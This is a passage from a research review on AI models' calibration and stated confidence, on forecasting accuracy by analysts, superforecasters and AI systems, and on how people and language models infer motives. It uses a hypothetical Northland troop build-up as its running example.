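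Work on this grew quickly from 2022, when Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence and Kadavath and colleagues found that models could state well-calibrated confidence if prompted suitably. In 2023 Xiong and colleagues reported that models' stated numbers were often too high, though more capable models did better. By 2024 there was evidence that training on human ratings of answers, a standard step in making a chat assistant, distorts a model's probability estimates. Ulmer and colleagues later collected 53 papers on the subject since 2022 and found that most used only numbers. They also tested five commercial models and found calibration errors of up to 44%. Some of the models used strengthening and weakening words in a way that made them sound surer when they were wrong.

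Newer models vary a great deal. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 original, unpublished multiple-choice questions with four options each. The models also stated a probability that each answer was right. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% gives a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. Five models scored worse than that baseline, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, which scored 0.367. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

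The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a model can get a low score partly by knowing more. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% for every answer. Its actual score was lower, so it must have given higher numbers, on average, to its right answers than to its wrong ones.

On another test, a very strong model hardly varied its confidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but only 102 of them (83%) were right. In a harder condition, with the evidence buried, it went below 90% on only five answers, and four of those were wrong. Its lower numbers seem to have been useful warnings of error, but it gave them so rarely that users would soon learn to ignore its stated confidence.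 Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, looked for the number for each phrase that best predicted whether GPT-4o's answer was right. On a set of science questions, that number was 0.355 for "very likely", which people read as 0.853, and 0.677 for "almost certain", which people read as 0.92. The most extreme figures are somewhat suspect, because "likely" came out at exactly zero and three unrelated phrases share the value 0.355, which suggests that GPT-4o used them only a handful of times. A more reliable finding is that reading the hedges as people do separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, but usually less well than methods based on token probabilities.

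Even good calibration doesn't let a model pick out its own mistakes. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong and tells right answers from wrong ones about as well as published methods do. To cut its errors to 5% by declining to answer, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. They argue that models should instead give uncertain answers with hedges that accurately reflect their confidence. The result is a good reason for an assistant to prefer answers hedged this way to refusals, at least for factual questions.

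### Rewarding honest confidence

Overconfidence comes partly from how developers train models to reason. The standard method gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of how confident the model sounds. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this teaches the model to guess, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right gets 0.1 on average, while admitting ignorance gets nothing.

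*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) turns to proper scoring rules for a remedy. These are scores that, like Brier's, reward a forecaster for honesty. The model gives both an answer and a confidence *p*, and earns a reward that depends on both. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a simple version:

reward = correct − (*p* − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 0.6, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. If it states 1, it expects only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. It might seem that a model could do well by choosing an answer it knows to be wrong and honestly giving it a confidence of zero. But when the stated confidence is honest, the expected reward works out as the square of the chance of being right, so it still pays to give the most probable answer.

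Other researchers have developed the idea further. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a Brier-type penalty directly to the confidence figure the model writes. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning as well as the figure at the end.

All these methods require someone to score each answer as 1 or 0. Forecasts of outcomes can eventually be scored, and forecasting records show how well models do on them. But it may never be possible to score a judgment about motive, so a developer can't directly use these methods to train a model to be calibrated about motives. The developer would have to hope that calibration learned on mathematics or trivia carries over. Liu and Cohan's results give some reason to doubt this, since a hedge's meaning shifted even between two sets of factual questions.

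### Questions without an answer key

Most of these tests use trivia, school science, mathematics or medicine, where somebody already knows the answer. Yona and colleagues explicitly set aside contested claims. The closest thing to a motive question is the "unknowable" category in the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, with questions such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The models chose from four options and mostly stated 25% confidence, which is right for a blind guess. They guessed correctly more often than that, so they were slightly underconfident. Motives are harder to test this way because the kiosk question has one correct answer among the listed options, while Northland's twelve-person cabinet may have had several motives that nobody has listed.

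Eikema and colleagues' measure of faithful expression can miss a model's uncertainty about motives, although faithful expression seems easier to test because their method needs no correct answers. Suppose an assistant says that Northland massed its troops to win concessions. In 20 more tries, it gives that explanation 12 times and says 8 times that the president wanted to impress voters. Both explanations can be true, so the second model would find no contradictions and would put internal confidence at 100%, even though the explanation changed. ffrench-Constant and colleagues mention a 2025 test by Yang and colleagues that similarly suggests estimates of a model's uncertainty can get worse when a question has several valid answers.

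Researchers could get round this by asking about each motive separately. They would ask the model many times whether Northland wanted concessions, then compare the share of yes answers with the hedge it used. The answers could still agree because they share a source. If most of the news coverage in the model's training data explained such build-ups as bids for concessions, it might answer yes 20 times out of 20. An assistant that then wrote "almost certainly" would be expressing its internal confidence accurately, but that confidence would rest on no better evidence than the coverage provided.

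## Forecasting records on political events

Most political forecasts can be marked right or wrong once their deadline has passed, but few institutions do this. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, point out that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy, so they don't know how good their forecasts are or in which direction they err.

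### Analysts and tournament forecasters

Mandel and Barnes studied 1,514 forecasts from reports that the Canadian unit that printed numbers out of ten beside its probability words produced between March 2005 and December 2011. Subject experts recorded whether each event had happened. The analysts put the probability on the correct side of 50% in 94% of the forecasts. Their average Brier score was 0.074, where lower is better. Giving the events' overall frequency as the probability every time would have scored 0.240.

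The analysts erred mainly by being too cautious. Events they called probable happened more often than they had forecast, and events they called improbable happened less often, with a typical gap of about 13 points. They were even more cautious on hard questions and on questions that mattered more to policy makers. Mandel and Barnes moved the forecasts away from 50%, so that 75% became 90% and 90% became 100%, and the typical gap fell below 5 points. But they chose this adjustment using the same forecasts they tested it on, and a unit that adopted it would have to call events certain when its analysts put them at 90%.

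Mandel and Barnes left some forecasts out of their average score. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst had not defined the event precisely enough. Roughly 16% of all forecasts had no number because the analyst had used a word like "could" or "might". The average score was still good when these forecasts were included, rising to 0.090 when unclear outcomes were counted as partly right or wrong and to 0.097 when each "could" was treated as 50%.

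These analysts' forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best experts in Philip Tetlock's earlier research on political judgment. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) responded in *Judging political judgment* with a concern about "apple-orange comparisons". Their concern seems fair, since analysts have some choice over what to forecast and can favour more predictable events. Mandel and Barnes's follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, covered 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 used probability words that could be converted to numbers. The analysts were again accurate but too cautious. They did as well on their reports' key judgments as on the rest, so easy forecasts on minor points don't explain the result.

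A tournament avoids the problem by giving everyone the same questions. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran a series of tournaments, and the Good Judgment Project recruited volunteers to compete. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 of these volunteers made on 380 yes-or-no questions. A typical question was whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. On average, the volunteers made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed.

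Volunteers who worked alone and without training had an average Brier score of 0.189. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. Those who worked in groups after an hour's training scored 0.136. The project assigned training and teams at random, so the training and teamwork probably account for the improvement. The top 2% of each year's forecasters, whom the project called "superforecasters", averaged 0.093. Their score on the median question was only 0.032, so a minority of questions with surprising outcomes must have produced much of their error.

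### What rounding costs

These records make it possible to work out what a reader loses when a forecaster gives a word instead of a number. Suppose the best available probability for an event is *p*, and the reader ends up with *r*. The expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even with the best forecast. The second is the penalty for moving from *p* to *r*. If a writer means 80% by "likely" and the reader hears 65%, the penalty is (0.65 − 0.80)² = 0.0225. The expected score worsens by 14%, from 0.16 to 0.1825.

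Because the error is squared, small shifts add little to the expected score. A 5-point shift adds 0.0025, a ninth as much as a 15-point shift. But the same shift matters more near the ends of the scale, where little uncertainty remains. Moving from 49% to 55% adds 0.0036 to an expected score of about 0.25, an increase of 1.4%, while moving from 1% to 7% adds the same amount to a score of 0.0099, an increase of 36%.

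Friedman and colleagues tested this by rounding each tournament forecast to the midpoint of its band and measuring how much worse the Brier scores became. They tried the seven bands in Directive 203, the US intelligence standard, and seven equal bands from another official scale. They also tried three bands, to represent analysts who use "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence as if these were probabilities, and two bands, to represent verbs such as "we judge", which indicate only that a claim is more likely true than not.

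| Forecasters | Average Brier score before rounding | Seven Directive 203 bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% worse | 0.5% worse | 5.9% worse | 15.0% worse |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 0.8% worse | 3.3% worse | 17.8% worse | 48.6% worse |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% worse | 40.4% worse | 236.1% worse | 562.0% worse |
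| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7% worse | 1.9% worse | 11.8% worse | 31.4% worse |

Superforecasters lost the most accuracy under every system. Many of their forecasts were justifiably close to 0% or 100%, so rounding discarded useful information. The huge percentage losses are a little misleading because they are averages of proportional changes, and the superforecasters' scores were often tiny to begin with. On the median question, Directive 203's bands made their scores only 1.7% worse. Those bands do much better than equal ones because they are narrow at the ends. A forecast of 1% becomes 3% under Directive 203 and about 7% under equal bands.

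Friedman and colleagues conclude that analysts should add numbers to their verbal likelihood judgments. Their figures are strong evidence against using "we judge" or confidence levels to express probability, but weak evidence against the official scale, which reduced ordinary forecasters' accuracy by less than 1%.

The stronger argument against using words alone is that readers misread them. Friedman and colleagues' calculation assumes a reader who takes "likely" to mean the midpoint of its band, 67.5%. If the writer's true figure is equally likely to be anywhere from 55% to 80%, rounding to that midpoint produces a mean squared error of 0.0052. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment with intelligence sentences, readers' interpretations of "likely" had a standard deviation of 13 points. Even if those readers were right on average, that spread would produce a mean squared error of 0.13² = 0.0169,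 about three times the rounding error. For "unlikely", the spread was 20.7 points and the error 0.043, about eight times the rounding error. An assistant that prints "likely (55–80%)" therefore keeps the small rounding error but avoids much of the larger error from misreading.

Differences of a single percentage point probably matter little. About three-quarters of the tournament forecasts were multiples of five, although forecasters could choose any whole percentage.

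### AI forecasters

Until recently, AI systems forecast less accurately than the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of how well language models predict real events. In October 2025 the best model on the test was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101, and *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters still had a modest lead.

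By July 2026, superforecasters' lead over AI systems had almost disappeared, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading AI system, from Cassi AI, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. That month the median forecast scored 69.3 on ForecastBench's index, where higher is better, and Lightning Rod's system Foresight-v3 came fourth with 67.7, according to the company's own *AI reaches human superforecaster range*.

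ForecastBench has two kinds of question. A program generates "dataset" questions from series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. "Market" questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on or forecast one-off events. Seventeen AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard for dataset questions. Cassi's system was the first AI entry to rank above them on market questions, which are closer to "will Northland invade?"

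The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with later entries. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, complained in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems were being compared with old human forecasts. The institute had listed the same weakness among its caveats and planned a new human round for the autumn. Many of the superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* thought AI did well where data were plentiful but struggled with geopolitical questions, where data are sparse and depend on context.

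Entrants can see the market's current price when they answer market questions. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that, by 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had scored worse than that price and none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. A system could therefore do very well on these questions by repeating the price, and an assistant that finds a well-used market on a user's question should probably start from its price.

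Metaculus, a forecasting platform, keeps the comparison current by giving people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answered 99 shared questions, and Metaculus combined each group's answers. The bots finished 1.25 points per question behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. In the second quarter of 2025 they had been 20 points behind. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer gap of 0.26 points, which could easily be luck (p = 0.935). Professionals still took the first four places in the individual rankings.

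In spring, the bots outscored the professionals by 3.47 points on 21 questions with numerical answers but trailed them by 2.51 points on 63 yes-or-no questions. Metaculus warns against reading much into such small samples. Many of the questions also had little to do with politics. Metaculus's typical examples include how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a separate tournament where they compete directly with people. An AI system from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, but he compares such results to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that bots equal the best people. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026),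 written in November, treats the Cup and ForecastBench as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions.

Nearly all the leading entries are specialised systems built around general models. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, discards what is stale or irrelevant, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to assess their reasoning. The assistant most people use does much less. Metaculus also entered general models with a news search and one plain prompt, which gives some idea of the difference. Only the best of these, which used GPT-5.1, made the spring top 20. A year earlier, a similar bot built on OpenAI's o1 won.

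Alexander puts general models about six months behind specialised ones at forecasting. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* used an older estimate of nine months. Either way the gap is short, and an assistant that searches the news can reasonably give numerical forecasts. An assistant that answers from memory may do much worse, because it won't know about recent events.

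### Models following a war

According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, many claims that models beat superforecasters were based on questions whose answers were already known. A model may have read about the outcome in training, and telling it to ignore what it knows doesn't work reliably. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) avoided this problem by asking about the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, which began after the models' training had ended.

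They picked 11 moments between 27 February, the day before the first strikes, and 6 March. For each moment, they gave five general models the news published up to then and asked several questions, for a total of 42. The news came from twelve outlets and grew from 158 articles to 1,787, and they dropped the oldest articles when the text became too long. The models analysed the situation and then stated a probability. Two researchers read every answer, extracted the probability and compared it with what had happened by the time of writing, at least a week later.

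The score was 1 minus the average distance between the probability and the outcome, so higher is better. If a model gives 70% to something that happens, it scores 0.70.

| Subject | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | 0.74 |
| Escalation and the entry of other countries | 13 | 0.67 |
| Economic effects | 9 | 0.79 |
| Political signals and the new Iranian leadership | 7 | 0.67 |
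| All questions | 42 | 0.72 |

The models did best on questions about chains of physical and economic consequences. When Qatar stopped producing natural gas, for example, they averaged 0.85 on questions such as whether prices would rise. They did worst, at 0.55, when asked on 3 March whether more countries would join the war, whether several would start ground operations and whether Iran would increase its support for Hezbollah. Li and colleagues conclude that models trace economic effects more reliably than they interpret "ambiguous strategic intent".

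That conclusion is plausible, but the score can't show that the models were badly calibrated on politics. Unlike the Brier score, it rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect to score 0.58 by reporting 70% and 0.70 by reporting 100%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave one outcome 80% on every question would average 0.68, about what the models scored on political signals. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave 88% would average 0.79, the models' score on economic signals. The political questions may therefore have been harder for anybody to predict. Li and colleagues acknowledge that bold forecasts raised some models' scores, and GPT-5.4's low overall score of 0.63 may partly reflect cautious forecasts.

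The questions were also loosely worded. Sixteen of the 42 began with "could", as in "Could the United States deploy ground forces if the conflict escalates further?" A model might reasonably answer yes to this because deployment is possible. None of the questions gave a deadline. Only seven were about political signals, which is a very small sample. Li and colleagues present the scores as supporting evidence for a case study, and the scores can't support much more than that.

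The models' reasoning on 27 February suggests that their account of what the Americans wanted depended partly on which question they were answering. Asked whether the United States would strike Iran, several replied that it had sent too large a force to back down easily, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 called the deployment "not merely signaling". Asked whether Washington might prefer sanctions or diplomacy, GPT-5.4 interpreted the same deployment as a bargaining tactic. When Li and colleagues asked how the crisis would end, all the models expected a fairly quick settlement and explained the build-up mainly as pressure for one. A user who asks an assistant "Will Northland invade?" and then "What deal would Northland accept?" may get two different explanations of why the same troops are there.

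### Conditional and causal forecasts

People who ask about a government's intentions often want a conditional forecast, such as the chance that Northland will invade if Southland joins the alliance. A model that does well on ordinary questions may not do well on these. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year before he wrote, and that the models of that time did significantly worse on them. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the best superforecasters were still ahead of the models. They would not guess how current systems compared with an average intelligent person, and were preparing a new test to find out.

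A causal forecast is harder still. Suppose Southland is more likely to join the alliance if its spies learn of a coming attack. The assistant puts 20% on an attack being imminent. If one is, it gives Southland an 80% chance of joining and Northland a 75% chance of invading. If not, it gives them 20% and 5%. Joining has no effect on the invasion in this example. Yet the chance of an invasion is 40% if Southland joins and about 9% if it doesn't, because joining is a sign that the attack was already coming. A user who took these accurate conditional forecasts as advice would wrongly conclude that the alliance was dangerous.

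One remedy is to split the forecast by the hidden factor, as the example does, and compare cases where that factor is the same. AI can do this for many more factors than a person would have patience for. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but knows of no study of how well it works. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Southland had stayed out, so the institute is using the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on. It is an open question whether skill at predicting what happens in the game carries over to real governments.

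### From "will they?" to "why?"

Forecasting records provide little evidence of how well anyone answers causal questions about the past, and "Why did Northland mass its troops?" is partly such a question. Mandel and Barnes sorted the judgments in each report and left out the explanatory ones. Friedman and colleagues studied only questions about future events. They expect precision to be at least as valuable for judgments about present facts, such as whether a state is pursuing nuclear weapons, but they had no data to test this.

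Some scored forecasts contain an explanation. One Canadian analyst wrote that "intense distrust" between a country and a group was almost certain (9/10) to stop them becoming closer allies. If the two did not become closer allies, the experts counted the forecast as correct, even if the real obstacle was money. A forecast can also score badly when its explanation is right. GPT-5.4's explanation was that Trump wanted leverage and leaned towards diplomacy, and the strikes began the next day. Its forecast did badly, but Trump may well have wanted leverage until he decided the talks had failed.

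Forecasters can also predict an action well without understanding the motive. Metaculus prompted its general models to consider how much time was left, what would happen if nothing changed, and one way the answer could be yes and one way it could be no. It also told them to give extra weight to the status quo, but did not ask them what anybody wanted. De Neufville thinks AI's great advantage is that it can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed analysis. Such a method might give a very good probability that Northland will cross the border by 30 June. An assistant has good grounds for stating that probability as a number, but the forecasting record gives it no comparable grounds for putting 70% on the motive "to win concessions".

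Intelligence agencies have made motive judgments without probabilities. In their 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US presidential election, they had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin wanted to undermine faith in American democracy. They also judged that he wanted to help Donald Trump win, the CIA and the FBI with high confidence and the National Security Agency (NSA) with only moderate confidence. Friedman and colleagues note that the report included a scale of probability words but used none of them in its key judgments. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether the NSA thought the second motive was less probable or only had less evidence for it.

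## Tests of how people and language models infer motives

### Reasoning from behaviour

If an assistant puts a probability on what Northland's leaders are up to, it mostly has to work from what they do. The standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under one explanation ÷ its probability under the other)

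Suppose the assistant is comparing a planned invasion with a bluff, and past build-ups suggest odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% chance of a planned invasion. Reporters then find field hospitals near the border. An army that expects casualties needs field hospitals, while a bluffing army can usually avoid the expense, so the assistant judges the hospitals six times as probable under a planned invasion as under a bluff. The odds become 6 to 4, and the chance of a planned invasion rises to 60%.

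State television then shows tanks arriving by train. The pictures are alarming, but they are equally probable under an invasion or a bluff, because a bluff also needs visible tanks. The assistant therefore multiplies the odds by 1 and stays at 60%. The president's statement that this is an exercise should not change the estimate either, since he would probably say it in both cases. Someone who asks only whether each item fits the invasion theory will count the tanks in its favour and become more certain without good reason.

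The figure of six is itself a judgment, and changing it changes the answer considerably. If the hospitals are only three times as probable under an invasion, the answer is 43%, and if they are twelve times as probable it is 75%. Another possible error is counting overlapping evidence twice. Reporters may also find blood supplies, and multiplying by six again would give 90%, but any field hospital would stock blood, so finding it adds almost no new evidence.

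The calculation also goes wrong if it leaves out a possible explanation. The hospitals might be part of a real exercise, with army medics practising. If the starting odds for invasion, bluff and exercise are 1 to 4 to 5, and the hospitals are three times as probable under an exercise as under a bluff, the odds become 6 to 4 to 15. Invasion is still more probable than bluff, by three to two, but its probability is only 24%.

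The explanations must also be mutually exclusive. An actor can want both to win concessions and to impress voters, so the assistant would have to compare wanting concessions with not wanting them, and then separately compare wanting to impress voters with not wanting to.

### How people misread each other's motives

Psychologists have long described a tendency for people to explain others' actions by character and their own by circumstances. Someone in Southland may blame the build-up on Northland's aggressive nature, while Northland's generals point to Southland's talks with the alliance. Later research found this contrast less consistent than the textbook version. A Southlander who reasons this way has not considered how likely an unaggressive government in Northland's position would be to carry out the same build-up.

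In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) asked people on opposite sides of a conflict how much each side was motivated by love for its own group and by hatred for the other. Higher numbers in the table mean a stronger motive, and only numbers in the same row can be safely compared.

| Who gave the ratings | Own side: love | Own side: hate | Other side: love | Other side: hate |
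|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 US Democrats and Republicans | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| 497 Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| 1,266 Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

All three groups thought their own side was motivated more by love than hatred, and the other side more by hatred than love. But the Palestinians rated their own side's love and hatred almost equally, so their asymmetry comes mostly from how they saw Israelis.

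Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency in people's answers, not a proven error. The ratings show that the two sides disagree, but not who is wrong. Waytz and colleagues do, however, cite earlier research indicating that aggression between groups comes at least as much from love of one's own side as from hatred of the other, which would put most of the error in people's view of their opponents.

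In another experiment, 331 Democrats and Republicans rated the other party, and some were offered money for accuracy. Those without the offer rated the other party's hatred at 5.27 and its love at 3.89. Those with it rated love higher than hatred, at 4.70 and 4.35, close to the ratings participants gave their own parties (4.66 for love and 4.09 for hatred). The money may have prompted them to imagine how their opponents see themselves, which is more accurate only if the parties are honest about themselves. But the result does show that people can produce the less hostile explanation when they have a reason to.

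Feeling threatened by another group seems to increase bias in how people judge motives. *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* reports two studies in which people who perceived more threat from the other group rated its motives more negatively, but rated their own group's motives no differently. A user in Southland who asks about the troops is likely to feel threatened in this way.

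Governments have experts and secret sources, but leaders and agencies don't necessarily look at the same evidence. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo read more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. They covered American views of Soviet intentions under Carter and in Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. She tested three accounts of how observers judge an adversary:

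- They look at costly actions, such as pulling out of a foreign war.
- They look at military strength and changes in it.
- They attend selectively, according to their own beliefs and the habits of their organisation.

The reasoning about the tanks also supports judging motives by actions that require a sacrifice. An actor with peaceful plans could take a step that requires no sacrifice just as easily as one with hostile plans, so an observer learns nothing about the actor's plans from it.

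Yarhi-Milo found most support for selective attention. Leaders gave weight to vivid information, above all their impressions of opponents they had met, and sometimes ignored costly signals. Intelligence agencies focused on weapons and forces, which they had the staff and expertise to track. Leaders often disregarded their own experts' evaluations, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* with her.

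Prior beliefs also mattered. An official who already distrusted an adversary could dismiss a concession as a trick even when it required a real sacrifice. This is reasonable up to a point, because someone who thinks a trick is likely should learn less from the concession. It becomes a mistake when nothing the adversary could do would reassure the official.

Yarhi-Milo's work shows what officials look at when they judge intentions, but not how often they are wrong. She did not try to say which officials were right, because she would first have had to establish what the German and Soviet leaders really intended. She also studied long-term intentions, which she separates from motives.

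### Whether models discount self-interested claims

Governments usually have an interest in which explanation of their actions people believe, so an assistant that repeats Northland's account of its "exercise" has to decide how much to trust it. *Under the Influence* (2026) summarises research showing that people are good at tracking how accurate a source has been, and that this skill appears early in childhood.

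Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared language models with people and with a mathematical model of a rational listener. The rational listener assumes that speakers choose their words by weighing the listener's gain against their own:

joint reward = λ × listener's gain + (1 − λ) × speaker's gain

Here λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. Suppose a product leaves the buyer 20 worse off and earns the recommender 100. For a stranger with λ = 0.1, the joint reward is 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 100 = 88, so the stranger recommends it. For a friend with λ = 0.9, it is 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 100 = −8, so the friend doesn't. A recommendation from the friend would therefore be evidence about the product, while the stranger would recommend it whether it was good or bad.

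The main experiment used scenarios about finance, property and medicine, in which four characters who differed in how close they were to the listener each recommended something under four levels of payment. The models rated what was recommended, and separately rated how much they trusted each character and how strong each incentive was. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's ratings rose and fell exactly with the ratings they were compared with.

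| Model | Correlation with rational listener | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was high (0.79) when it received the advice itself but fell to −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received the advice. This is worrying because assistants' job is to help users. Wu and colleagues fed each model's own trust ratings into the rational listener, so the middle column shows whether a model's judgments were consistent with each other. A model with poor judgment about whom to trust could still score well on this measure.

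Performance was much worse on real material. Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked three models to rate the product, the channel's trustworthiness and the channel's gain from the deal. The correlations between the models' ratings and the rational listener's ranged from about 0 to 0.19. Adding an instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation for all twelve combinations of model and prompt, eight of them significantly, but the highest was only 0.31. The models also did worse on longer transcripts.

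The material may explain part of the collapse. Every segment was a paid advertisement, so incentives probably varied much less than in the invented scenarios, and a narrow range lowers a correlation even for a careful reader. The transcripts also contained product information that the rational-listener model does not use. Still, a government press release is more like a YouTube transcript than a two-line scenario, and adding the extra instruction takes a developer almost no effort.

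These experiments test how a model uses a known motive, which is a different skill from inferring an unknown one from someone's actions. In the main experiment, Wu and colleagues told the models exactly what each speaker stood to gain.

### Hidden intentions in games

Games let researchers test how well players infer motives, because the correct answer is known. Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used a six-player word game in *Inferring Latent Intentions*. Five players receive the same word, such as "banana", and the sixth, the spy, receives a related word, such as "apple". No player, including the spy, knows who the spy is. In each round, each player describes their word in one truthful sentence, then everyone votes to remove a suspect. The spy wins by staying in until two players are left, or if the vote ties three rounds in a row.

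Quan and colleagues built three kinds of player from each of four models, including GPT-4o. The first reasoned only from the descriptions, the second first guessed the other players' roles, and the third also used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical steps. As spies, the three kinds won 9.58%, 13.75% and 17.08% of their games, respectively. These percentages match 23, 33 and 41 wins out of 240, so the gain from guessing roles could easily be luck, though the gap between 23 and 41 probably isn't.

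There was no human comparison, but if everyone voted at random, the spy would reach the last two in a third of games. The best spy, GPT-4o with the theorem prover, won a third of its 30 games in a separate contest against GPT-4o-mini. Most other spies did much worse, so the voters must have been better than chance at spotting the odd word.

Quan and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the "intention" here is only a role. A player who works out that somebody holds "apple" has learned nothing about why that person does anything. A spy's success depends on blending in as well as on reading other people.

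Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, came closest to testing motive inference itself. They compared several recent models with people on two games from cognitive science in which players' choices reflect motives such as greed or dislike of risk. The models predicted players' choices nearly as well as people did. But the models' accuracy did not improve over the rounds, and unlike people, they could not identify a player's motive and use it to predict the same player's choices in a new game.

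That result fits the forecasting record and suggests a practical risk. If an assistant correctly predicts Northland's next three moves, it may seem to understand the country's leaders, and a user might then trust its account of the leaders' motives.

One of the two games Shrestha and colleagues used was the inspection game, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) reports no significant difference in winnings in this game between people and GPT-5, or between people and GPT-4.1 when a prompt made it predict its opponent first. The two results are compatible because a player can win by predicting the opponent's next choice without being able to say what the opponent wants.

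Crisis simulations that measure how language models would act can be mistaken for tests of how well they infer motives. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, had six models play governments and other organisations in exercises written for students. The models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of cases in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. They explained their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation, with little adversarial reasoning. They might still recognise hostile motives in others, which the exercises didn't test.

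### When the country or the language changes

In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to rate two policies from 0 to 100: a shared digital customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyber incidents. Only the foreign power said to support the policy changed between versions of the text. Each cell below gives the average rating when the model stated only a score, then the average when it also had to give reasons.

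| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 / 82.2 | 78.6 / 82.5 | 66.6 / 70.2 | 63.2 / 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 / 72.0 | 72.0 / 72.0 | 54.5 / 53.9 | 56.9 / 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 / 85.0 | 83.0 / 81.2 | 49.9 / 69.2 | 36.2 / 52.2 |
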